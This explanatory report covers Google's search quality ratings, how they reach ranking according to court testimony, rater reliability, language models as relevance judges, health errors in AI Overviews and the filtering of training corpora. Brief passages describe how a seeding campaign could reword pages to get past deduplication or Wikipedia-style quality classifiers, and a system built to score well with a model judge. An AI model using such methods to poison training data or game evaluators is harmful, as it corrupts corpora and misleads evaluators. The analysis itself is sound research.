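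Google said that its ranking system does not identify whether content is factually accurate. Raters can compare a suspicious claim with what experts say, but the system described in the paper ranked pages mainly by signals about their source, such as links. A false statement on a respected medical site could therefore rank above a correct one on a nurse's little-known blog.

The raters' rules also don't describe exactly what the software does. In May 2026 John Mueller of Google said the guidelines are worth reading but are "not a guide for search ranking", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported. A medical site that adds its doctors' qualifications to every article may satisfy a rater but won't necessarily rank higher.

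### Pages about AI

Google doesn't mention AI in its definition of YMYL or its table of example topics. Its warnings about generative AI concern how people make pages. Whether a page about AI counts as YMYL depends, as with any other page, on the harm its content could do.

An article about using a chatbot for medical advice easily qualifies as YMYL. If it tells readers to describe their chest pain to a chatbot before deciding whether to call an ambulance, it is giving advice about when to seek emergency care, one of Google's clearest examples of a YMYL topic. The author would need medical expertise, not just knowledge of language models. A patient could still write a good page about discussing a diagnosis with a chatbot, as long as it didn't encourage anyone to skip treatment.

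A page that hosts the chatbot itself is harder to grade. Google treats interactive features as part of a page's main content, and gives the Highest rating to a body mass index calculator from an institute of the US National Institutes of Health. A rater can test a calculator with a few numbers, but a few minutes of testing would reveal much less about a chatbot, because it may answer the same question differently the next day, or give good advice about colds and bad advice about drug interactions.

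It is less clear whether a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe counts as YMYL. Many people discuss the subject casually with friends, and a small error in a predicted date is unlikely to injure anyone. But Google treats an article about nuclear power as YMYL because information about energy sources could significantly affect global industries and society. By the same reasoning, a serious forecast about AI would probably qualify, especially if it urged readers to support a law or move their savings.

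The rater would then have to look for an expert consensus, but experts disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is. An alarming forecast and a reassuring one could therefore both get good grades if they reported the evidence accurately and came from people who knew the field. A sensational headline would still count against either. For example, Google considers it a sign of low quality when an article about a dead fish on a beach has a title asking whether the world is about to end.

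A short story about a robot is normally not YMYL. Readers want to enjoy it, so a rater would judge its originality and the writer's skill, not whether real robots work that way. But Google applies YMYL standards to art that sets out to inform people or sway their opinion on a YMYL topic, which might include a story written to persuade voters to ban robots from hospitals. Plenty of serious fiction has some kind of message, and Google doesn't say how strong the message has to be for those standards to apply.

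Other pages about AI range from high-stakes to harmless. An advertisement for trading software that promises guaranteed profits clearly concerns financial security, while tips for generating funny pictures of a cat are about as harmless as advice on washing jeans. If Google classed all of AI as a high-stakes topic, raters would have to demand expert credentials for the cat picture tips too.

In all of these cases, the harm begins with a person who views the page. Google's definition includes harm to people whom that viewer affects and to society, but not harm that reaches people through a model trained on the text. A story about a robot that deceives its owners could count as harmless on a blog that no one reads, even if a crawler had copied it into a training corpus.

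## How ratings reach the search results

Ratings affect ranking indirectly. Engineers use them to decide which changes to the ranking software to keep, and to train parts of that software. The ratings "do not directly impact ranking", according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*.

Google describes the testing openly, but most of what outsiders know about the training comes from United States v. Google, an antitrust case that the US Justice Department and 11 states brought in 2020. During the case, Google's engineers had to explain how search works, some under oath. The court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and decided on remedies in 2025.

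### One ranking change from idea to launch

Suppose an engineer notices that searches about children's medicines often lead to pages by people without medical training. She writes a change to the ranking software that should favour hospitals and pharmacists, and wants to know whether it works. Pandu Nayak described the next steps in his October 2023 testimony (transcript in The Capitol Forum, 2023).

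Google keeps sets of queries sampled from real searches, such as the set of 15,000 that Nayak used as his example. Raters have already graded the results for these queries, and Google has combined the grades into one score for the set. The engineer runs the same queries through her altered software. Most of the results are the same pages as before, perhaps in a different order, so she can reuse their grades. Raters grade only the results they haven't seen, and Google then scores the new version and compares it with the old one.

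The engineer can reuse so many grades that the test needs little new work from raters. Nayak told the judge that engineers need little or no approval to run one, so they run many. Side-by-side experiments are slower because raters have to compare the old and new results afresh each time, and Google runs far fewer of them.

Live tests on real searchers need more approval, and they can make a good change look bad. Nayak testified in the morning session, which The Capitol Forum (2023) also published, that small improvements in page quality tend to go with slightly worse results in live experiments. If Google demotes clickbait, some people still go looking for it, and this counts as a loss in the experiment. The engineer's change could have the same problem.

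Experienced engineers and data scientists then review all the evidence, along with legal and privacy experts, and decide whether to launch. They also consider how much computing capacity the change needs, how much it slows down searches and how much complexity it adds, so they may reject a change even if it raises the raters' score.

In 2023, Google ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 16,871 live experiments, and launched 4,781 changes, about one for every 150 quality tests. In an earlier year, it counted 383,605 quality tests, 62,937 side-by-side experiments and just over 3,600 improvements, so testing has grown faster than launches. Most quality tests are an engineer's quick trial of an idea, and many need no new ratings, so raters don't start from scratch for each one.

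### Turning grades into one number

Google calls its main score "information satisfaction", or IS. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines raters' judgments of whether results are relevant and whether they come from reliable sources. Google also tracks page quality separately. To give the court a sense of scale, Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point.

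Google hasn't disclosed the formula for IS. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard textbook measure of search quality, shows how a calculation of this kind can work. It gives each result points for its grade, then divides them by a number that grows with each step down the page, because people are less likely to look at lower results. If g₁ is the grade of the top result, g₂ the grade of the next one and so on, then:

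DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …

Suppose a parent searches for how much fever medicine to give a three-year-old. Raters grade each result, and Highly Meets counts for 3 points, Moderately Meets for 2, Slightly Meets for 1 and Fails to Meet for 0. An engineer's change to the search engine reorders three of the old results and replaces a useless page with one the raters haven't seen before. They grade the new page Moderately Meets.

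| Position | Divide by | Old result | Points | New result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Moderately Meets (2) | 2.00 | Highly Meets (3) | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | Fails to Meet (0) | 0.00 | Slightly Meets (1) | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2.00 | Highly Meets (3) | 1.50 | Moderately Meets (2) | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.32 | Slightly Meets (1) | 0.43 | Moderately Meets (2) | 0.86 |
| Total | | | 3.93 | | 5.49 |

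Some queries have many good pages and others have few, so raw totals are hard to compare. Engineers usually divide each total by the highest total possible for that query. Here, the best four of the five graded pages, in the ideal order, would score 5.69. Dividing by 5.69 gives the old results 69 out of 100 and the new ones 96.

The last step is to average the scores over all the queries. A 27-point improvement on one query raises the average of a 15,000-query set by less than 0.002 points. If IS worked like this, a half-point increase would require 27-point gains on about 270 queries, which helps explain why Nayak considers half a point a lot.

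The choice of formula affects the outcome. A common version of DCG gives 7 points for the grade worth 3 here and 3 points for the grade worth 2, which rewards excellent results much more than decent ones. This example also ignores reliability. Google, not the raters, must decide how to weigh a source's trustworthiness against its relevance.

The score also depends on what Google shows the raters. Google grades Bing's results in the same way as its own, and Nayak estimated that Google had led by three to four points at various times. Blind Five Year Old's *What Pandu Nayak Taught Me About SEO* reports that Google told Australia's competition regulator that IS is "measured blind", which presumably means that raters don't know whose results they are grading. But some years ago Google decided to run all its rater experiments with mobile results. The US Department of Justice (2023) argued in its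 trial slides that this understated Bing's quality, and quoted an August 2020 exhibit: "On Desktop, Google is comparable to Bing". Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, testified that he knew only about the mobile experiments. Google's lead may therefore not hold on desktop computers.

Google has some evidence that the IS score measures something people care about. In a series of experiments, Google found that changes in the score went along with changes in how much people used search. Its data scientists warned that they had tested only a limited range of changes, and that a much larger drop in quality might drive away more people than these results suggest.

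### Ratings as training data

To rank results for a typical query, Google's software retrieves tens of thousands of pages from the index, uses quick calculations to cut them to several hundred, and then scores those more carefully to choose about ten for the first page. The process uses several hundred signals, and raters' grades help engineers tune many of them.

In a call with one of Google's expert witnesses, Hyung-Jin Kim, the engineer who started Google's page quality team, explained how ratings reach the search results. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) contains notes from the call. For most signals, engineers take data such as a page's content, users' clicks and "label data from human raters", and run a regression, which finds the curve that best fits the data. For example, they might compare raters' grades with the number of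 good sites that link to each page to work out how much another link should add to a page's score. They could then apply that curve to pages no rater has graded.

Google also uses ratings to train several machine learning models. One is RankBrain, which Google introduced in 2015 and which adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 results. Google first trains it on queries and clicks, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of rater data. Nayak agreed that Google couldn't train RankBrain on rater data alone.

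RankEmbed BERT finds pages that an ordinary word search might miss. It converts queries and pages into lists of numbers and looks for pages whose numbers are close to the query's. A parent who describes a fever in unusual words could still find a hospital page that is worded differently. Nayak testified that Google trains this model on clicks and queries and also fine-tunes it on ratings. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), search logs and raters' scores are the two main sources of data for the RankEmbed models.

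Google hasn't published the details of the fine-tuning. In a standard method, software adjusts the model's parameters so that a page with a good grade is closer to the query than a page with a bad one. The model uses the same parameters for every query and page, so each adjustment can also move pages no rater has seen.

The Justice Department's slides list two further components, QBST and Term Weighting, and note that for each "the ranking integration is trained on rating data". This probably means that ratings help determine how much each component influences the final ranking.

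Clicks supply far more data than raters do. Google's Navboost system uses 13 months of clicks and queries. In its 2024 ruling, the court equated this with more than 17 years of Bing's data and called user data "a critical input" at every stage of the search process. Raters' grades mostly correct and refine systems that have learned a great deal from clicks.

In the US Department of Justice's notes, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak explained that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, partly because people can easily manipulate them. He also described an early signal based on how often people clicked a link after seeing it. Searchers click links near the top more often, so the signal favoured links already there, and an engineer had to correct for position.

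### Does the court evidence contradict Google?

Google's statement that ratings don't directly affect rankings is accurate if "directly" means looking up a page's grade and moving the page accordingly. Nothing in the testimony suggests that Google does this. Nayak testified that Google treats the deep learning models' outputs as additional signals and balances them against others, such as page quality, partly because engineers find these models hard to understand and control.

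But the statement is incomplete, because Google uses ratings to build its software as well as to test it. A reader could easily miss this on the page about testing, where Google says that ratings help it "benchmark" results. Google had already acknowledged this use in its 2023 overview of the rating programme, which mentions giving its systems good and bad examples, so the court evidence adds detail to something Google had disclosed in general terms.

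In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*, the writer wasn't sure whether Kim meant that Google used raters' scores directly in ranking or only in regression analysis. The notes of Kim's call describe regression analysis. They are informal, and Google's lawyers took part in the call while Google was trying to show that rivals could easily copy its signals. That is a reason to treat Kim's remarks about copying with caution, but his remarks about rater data agree with Nayak's sworn testimony.

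Suppose a rater gives Sam's page a bad grade for a query about painkiller doses, and Google includes that grade in its training data. The next version of a model might rank Sam's page lower, along with similar pages by other people. The grade would be only one of many examples that contributed to the drop, and other signals could cancel out its effect.

Outsiders can't check how much any set of grades matters, because Google keeps the grades private. The court ordered Google to share the click and query data behind RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but not the raters' scores, which the plaintiffs had agreed Google could withhold. Google has appealed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* reported Google's argument that spammers could use the web index data it must share to reverse-engineer some of its algorithms.

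### A few judgments and billions of pages

If Nayak's example set had ten results for each of its 15,000 queries, raters would grade 150,000 results, or about one for every million pages in Google's index. Google has other query sets, but raters will never see most of the index.

Raters' judgments affect results they haven't rated because engineers try to fix general problems instead of individual results. Nayak recalled reports that a search for "did the Holocaust occur" had returned a Holocaust denier's page at the top. Google responded by changing its ranking so that reliable results would come first. Its staff sometimes block illegal or policy-violating pages by hand, but that is separate from the raters' work.

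Page quality is especially easy to extend in this way. Kim said that Google's quality score for a page depends mostly on the site it belongs to and changes little from query to query, so Google can calculate it for pages that nobody has searched for yet.

Mistakes can spread in the same way. If the guidelines lead raters to undervalue careful amateurs, a signal fitted to their grades will tend to score amateurs' pages too low, even pages no rater has opened. Tests based on ratings are unlikely to reveal the problem, because the raters who grade the new results follow the same guidelines. Google would have to find it another way, such as through live experiments or complaints, and a small site that loses its visitors may not know why.

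## How reliable the ratings are and what they achieved

Google tests its ranking software against raters' grades and partly trains it on them, so it matters whether two raters would give the same page the same grade. Google doesn't appear to have published how often they do. Researchers have usually found moderate agreement among other people who do similar work.

### How often people agree

A simple percentage exaggerates agreement, because two people who grade at random will sometimes choose the same grade. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

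κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pages on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned grades at their usual rates without looking at the pages. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters sort two batches of 100 medical pages into "acceptable" and "poor". Each rater calls 50 pages poor in the first batch and 10 in the second.

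| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say acceptable | 42 | 82 |
| Both say poor | 42 | 2 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

For the second batch, the probability that both raters say "acceptable" by chance is 0.9 × 0.9, and the probability that both say "poor" by chance is 0.1 × 0.1, for a total of 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Eighteen of these pages got a "poor" from at least one rater, but only two got it from both. If dangerous pages are rare in a sample, raters can agree most of the time and still be bad at finding them.

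*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) collected kappas from earlier studies. Several of those studies used documents from TREC, an annual exercise in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares search systems on the same queries.

| What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Relevance, two groups of trained assessors | 0.52 |
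| Relevance of 120 documents, crowd workers | 0.24 to 0.52 |
| Relevance of the same documents, workers in a controlled lab | 0.58 |
| Relevance of medical documents | 0.41 |
| Whether web pages were spam | 0.56 |

These samples differ, so small gaps between the figures mean little. In another study that Thomas and colleagues cite, assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their own first label only 52% of the time.

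The spam figure is the closest of these to a Page Quality rating, though deciding whether a page is spam is easier than choosing among nine positions on a slider. A checklist of narrow questions about credibility may produce better agreement than a general question about trust. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used a program to check health pages for items such as a credentialed author, references and a funding disclosure. The program agreed with human coders on 84% of 174 judgments, with a kappa of 0.68, the same as in the first batch above. This is limited evidence, because the test was small and compared software with people.

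### When disagreement matters

An engineer testing a ranking change mostly needs to know which version is better, and for that purpose many wrong grades are harmless. If one rater grades a page too generously and another grades the next too strictly, the errors tend to cancel out over a large set of queries.

In 1998, Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested whether the choice of assessor changes how search systems rank. She scored the same 33 system runs with judgments from different assessors, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.94. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the rankings disagreed on only about 3% of the pairs.

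Her result surprised her colleague Ian Soboroff, who wondered how bad the judgments could get before the ranking became unreliable. Soboroff (2024) recounts in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that he and two co-authors replaced the assessors' choices with random picks from the documents the systems had retrieved. The best systems then looked like the worst, because the random picks rewarded systems for finding what many others had found, while the best systems had found relevant documents that the others missed.

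Rating errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Thomas and colleagues give the example of someone who searches for a website by name because they want to go there. If raters don't realise this, they will undervalue that site, and hiring more raters with the same misunderstanding won't help. A high kappa wouldn't reveal the problem, because kappa measures only how much raters agree with each other.

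### Lay raters and doctors

Agnoli and colleagues had human coders without clinical training check whether health pages named qualified authors and cited references. To check whether medical advice was right, they relied not on these coders but on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, for which physicians wrote marking criteria. One criterion awards seven points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another deducts eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

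A careful lay rater could look up the rule about antibiotics in a minute. But a rater who had never heard of warfarin might not notice anything odd about the advice on the missed dose, especially if the page looked professional.

Doctors also disagree with one another. When physicians judged whether answers met criteria like these, their agreement was 0.681 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so nobody can score well just by choosing the more common verdict. The score isn't on the same scale as kappa, but it shows that replacing lay raters with doctors would not produce a single undisputed set of grades.

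No published experiment has had doctors and ordinary raters grade the same medical pages under Google's guidelines. Without one, nobody outside Google can say how many dangerous pages ordinary raters approve, or how often they mark down sound advice because its author lacks a medical degree.

### Could language models replace the raters?

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, began using language models for much of this work in late 2022. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to know which labellers agreed most closely with the people who had made the searches. Employees, contractors and members of the public had marked results from their own searches as good, neutral or bad. Microsoft used these ratings to build a test set of about 2.5 million pairs, each with a better and a worse result, in about ten languages.

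| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 |
| Best crowd workers | 19% higher | 5 |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | 1/20 |

The figures depend on Microsoft's own contracts, training and private prompts, so they don't show how GPT-4 would have compared with Google's raters. Microsoft still had people re-label a sample of the model's work every week.

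On 3,000 pairs of queries and TREC documents, GPT-4's kappa with human assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 depending on what the prompt included. Paraphrases of the best prompt produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72. Telling the model it was a "search quality rater" made its labels slightly worse on average, while asking it to score topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall grade improved them a lot.

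Other researchers objected to the whole idea of using LLMs to judge relevance. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz, Clarke and colleagues (2023) wrote that their main concern was that "LLMs are not people." A search engine is supposed to be useful to people, and a model may differ from them in ways nobody has noticed.

Soboroff argues that an answer key limits what a test can measure. If a model writes the key, a search system loses points when it finds a good page that the model misjudged. A human key has the same limit, but matching human judgment was the original goal. He also argues that judging relevance and ranking pages are the same task. If a model is good enough to grade the results, developers will want to use it to produce them, and the test will then compare the model with itself.

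Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, showed how replacing human judges with a model could go wrong. They re-examined results from TREC 2024, where the rankings of 75 systems based on a model's judgments and on human judgments agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Much of that agreement came from weak systems that any judge could spot. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, which means the two methods ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently.

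One team had built an entry to score well with a model judge. It ranked fifth under the model's judgments and 28th under people's. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system re-ranking its results using the model's judgments. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when the same model graded them, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judgments.

Re-ranking improved the results according to human judgments, so the model was useful as part of a search engine even though it was poor at evaluating engines that contained it. But those judgments covered only 27 queries, and some of the differences among the top systems may be noise.

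Later work has not settled the dispute. Studies of Brazilian Portuguese collections, summarised in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), found that model judgments ranked systems much as human judgments did on some measures, but not on the number of relevant results in the first ten. On medical criteria, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681). Much stronger models are now available and probably make fewer mistakes, but search companies can also use them in their ranking systems, so the circularity remains.

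Microsoft's method avoids part of the problem because real searchers supply the judgments that ratings are checked against. This works well when searchers know what a good result is, as with a restaurant or a football score, but much less well when a parent looks up a child's painkiller dose and doesn't know the right answer.

### Did the stricter standard improve the links?

The nearest thing to a before-and-after test is a change to Google's ranking software on 1 August 2018, which search marketers called the "Medic" update. PR Daily's *How Google's Medic update affects health care SEO* cites a count by the search journalist Barry Schwartz, in which more than 41% of some 300 affected websites dealt with health, fitness or medicine. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reported that alternative medicine sites suffered especially badly, although John Mueller of Google had said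 the update didn't target health. Both accounts could be right if Google had changed how it measures trustworthiness in general. Such a change would have affected health sites most, because the software gives trustworthiness more weight on YMYL searches.

Strzelecki (2020), in *Google Medical Update*, followed 21 health websites from ten European countries, using a marketing company's estimates of their search traffic. Each site's traffic was set to 100 two days before the update. The median fell to 70 by January 2019 and 52 by June, then recovered slightly to 58 by the end of November.

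Strzelecki found the sites by searching for "google medical update" in each country's web domain. Such a search may well turn up sites because they lost traffic, and the study had no comparison group. Strzelecki also assumed that poor content explained the losses. Most of the sites did offer pseudo-therapies or unsupported health tips, but the sample also included BMI Healthcare, a British private hospital group, whose estimated traffic fell by 29%. The traffic data also do not show whether people who stopped visiting these sites found better advice elsewhere.

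Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, put 150 yes-or-no health questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and used software to extract an answer from each of the first 20 results. Many pages gave no clear answer. Among those that did, 80 to 90% were correct, but the researchers still called the share of wrong answers worrying.

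The engines did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their first result or of their first 20 results combined. Accuracy also didn't drop noticeably for results further down the list. A simulated searcher who accepted the first answer did at least as well as one who compared three answers and took the majority view.

*Quality of Online Information on Multiple Myeloma Available for Laypersons*, a 2022 study of pages about a blood cancer, also found no significant difference in quality scores between sites from Google, Bing and Yahoo. The engines often returned the same sites, which makes this result less surprising. Their 114 relevant listings came from only 63 websites.

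If Google's guidelines gave it a large advantage over its rivals in medical accuracy, these comparisons should have shown some sign of it, but samples this small could easily have missed a modest advantage. They also can't show what Google's results would look like without the stricter standard, because Bing also uses human and model judgments of quality.

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues compared Google's top five links for thousands of health questions with the pages that its AI-written summaries cited. The top links scored better on four of six credibility criteria, which is some evidence that Google's ranking system favours credible sources, at least compared with the summaries. But those criteria, such as a qualified author, resemble the signs that Google tells its raters to look for. A ranking system tuned to those signs would score well on them even if the medical information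 in its top links were no more accurate.

Strzelecki's study didn't cover financial searches, and comparable audits of them are hard to find. No one seems to have asked Google the same health questions every year and had doctors grade the links, which would at least show whether the results were improving.

Even if search results clearly improved, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the raters. Google launches thousands of ranking changes a year and uses clicks and many other signals alongside the grades, while websites rewrite their pages and people ask new questions. Google could isolate the effect of the stricter standard by running two versions of its software on the same medical queries, one without the extra weight for trustworthiness, and asking doctors to grade the results without knowing which version produced them. Isolating the effect of the raters would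 also require rebuilding parts of the software without their grades, and outsiders can't run either test.

### Health errors in AI Overviews

AI Overviews, which appear above the links, need separate evidence because the language model can misread a reliable page or leave out a crucial warning. The marketing company Ahrefs found these summaries on 44.1% of medical YMYL queries, more than twice the overall rate, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*.

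In January 2026 the Guardian reported several errors in summaries it had shown to charities and medical experts. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A cancer charity said this was the opposite of safe advice, because patients who followed it might become too weak for treatment. Another summary listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which it isn't.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the summaries linked to reputable sources and advised people to consult experts, and that the vast majority were accurate. It then removed the summaries for two questions about the normal range for liver tests. Slightly different wordings, such as "lft reference range", still produced a summary, according to *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's follow-up.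 The summaries about cancer and mental health stayed up.

Google gave a fuller defence in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026), saying that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate". This could be true and the critics could still be right. A list of normal values for liver tests may be correct for some patients and wrong for others, depending on age and sex. The British Liver Trust pointed out that people with serious liver disease can also have normal results, so even a correct number can falsely reassure someone who needs a doctor.

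The Guardian chose its examples because they looked wrong, so they don't show how common such errors are. Agnoli and colleagues tested more broadly by sending 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026. Google showed a summary for 96.4% of them. The researchers estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the summary included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

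For some questions, the physicians' criteria named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to watch for, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions contained such a claim. This figure covers only questions where the doctors had anticipated a particular mistake, so it isn't the rate for all health summaries. The questions were also longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words. The criteria were written for chatbot conversations, and a brief summary could lose many points just for leaving things out.

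Summaries with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). A summary's accuracy was also unrelated to how well its sources supported its statements. Google's point that its summaries link to reputable websites is therefore a weak defence of what the summaries say.

These summaries may also be less reliable on health than on most other subjects. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a more general audit in which about one claim in nine lacked support from its source. The two audits used different questions and methods, so the size of the gap between their results is uncertain.

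The raters' stricter standard for web pages may work well for links but have little influence on what a language model writes from the linked pages, so these errors in AI Overviews don't show that the standard has failed. Google's raters also grade some AI Overviews, but outsiders can't tell whether the raters missed errors like these or caught them and Google showed the summaries anyway.

The harm is even harder to measure than the errors. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the company's platform and the person has no way to report it. In November 2026, Liver UK (formerly the British Liver Trust) joined Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and other charities in asking the British government to set safety standards for AI-generated health information and monitor its effects on patients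 (Liver UK, 2026).

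## How training corpora are filtered and where people take part

Google's engineers test a ranking change against raters' grades. Curators of training text usually test a filter by training small models on the text it keeps and evaluating those models on benchmarks. People design the filters and sometimes inspect the results, but they grade very few documents.

### From web crawl to training mixture

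Commercial developers reveal little about their training corpora, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the corpus for its Olmo 3 models. The team started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the latest from the end of 2024, which together contained 252.6 billion documents.

First, a program extracts the text from each page by stripping out the code and, ideally, the menus. For an earlier corpus called FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) compared extraction programs partly by looking at the output themselves, then confirmed their choice by training models on the extracted text.

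The Olmo team's software next applied simple rules to drop pages from blocklisted spam and pornography sites, documents that were too short or too long, and documents full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier then detected each document's language, and the software kept only those in English. Together, these steps removed 84.6% of the documents.

The software then removed copies in three passes. It looked for exact copies, for documents that differed only in details such as a header, and for long passages that appeared in more than one place.

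| After this step | Documents left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Rules and language detection | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Selection for the final mixture | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

Removing duplicates can make training text worse. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their snapshots at once, only about 10% of one old snapshot remained, and a model trained on that 10% did worse than one trained on the text they had discarded. The remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages tend to appear repeatedly, so a page with no copies is often junk. Penedo and colleagues therefore removed duplicates within each snapshot separately. The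 Olmo team removed them everywhere and later repeated the documents it considered best.

Penedo and colleagues set their software to catch documents that were at least 75% alike, so a seeding campaign would have to reword each document thoroughly to get past it.

Two more classifiers sorted the remaining 9.7 billion documents. The first assigned each document to one of 24 broad topics, such as politics or software development. The second gave each document a quality score, which the team used to divide each topic into 20 tiers.

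To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and used the results to predict the best mixture. The chosen mixture contained much more text about science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within each topic, the team favoured the higher tiers. In one of its examples, the bottom 40% of documents are removed and each document in the top 5% appears seven times.

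These proportions depend on the tests used to set them. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to set such mixtures, used 52 tests covering mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. A curator who relied on tests like these could greatly change the amount of text about AI in a corpus without meaning to, since the tests aren't designed to detect how that text affects a model.

Web pages make up 76% of the Olmo mixture, and most of the rest is academic PDFs and computer code. The team used human annotators while preparing the PDFs. Some PDFs contained personal information, which is acceptable to publish in a conference paper but not in a bank statement. The annotators helped identify which types of document their owners had never meant to publish, and which personal details mattered. Language models then applied the resulting rules and removed 4.9% of the PDFs. This step is the closest the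 pipeline comes to Google's stricter standard for some pages, though it protects privacy and doesn't check accuracy.

For web pages, only the blocklist considers who published the text. The quality classifier uses only the words of the text, not the author's qualifications or the site's reputation. If Sam's painkiller post gave the wrong dose, its score would probably hardly change, because only a number or two would be different.

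### How a quality classifier learns from labels

To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb released in 2024, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a quality classifier on those scores. Using a large model to score every page would have been too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling just the text that ended up in FineWeb-Edu would cost about $46 million, even with one of Google's cheaper models.

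The solution is to train a small model to imitate the large one. The small model first converts a page into a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, that represent its wording and subject. In the simplest version, it then calculates a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights and the constant b start out arbitrary. If Llama gave a page 4 and the small model gives it 2.5, the error is 1.5. Software adjusts both the weights and b to minimize the average squared error over the labelled pages used for training. Curators check the result on labelled pages held back from training, then run the small model on the whole corpus.

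The threshold greatly affects how much text remains. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion of them, or 36%, and a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion, or about 9%.

Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But a classifier trained this way also reproduces the errors of the model that labeled its training data. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three similar classifiers, 5% to 7% of the pages moved from below the threshold of 3 to above it, so a seeding campaign could use the same method to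 get pages past a filter.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had three master's students grade each of 100 pages using Llama's grading instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores rose most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. Still, the gap suggests that part of the problem is in the labels themselves.

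Several later projects kept the method but changed the labels. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German text, used separate scores for coherence, information value and educational quality, all based on labels from a newer Llama model. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), researchers graded 50 Romanian texts by hand and added 50 translated texts that already had scores. They used these 100 texts to choose the language model that would label the rest.

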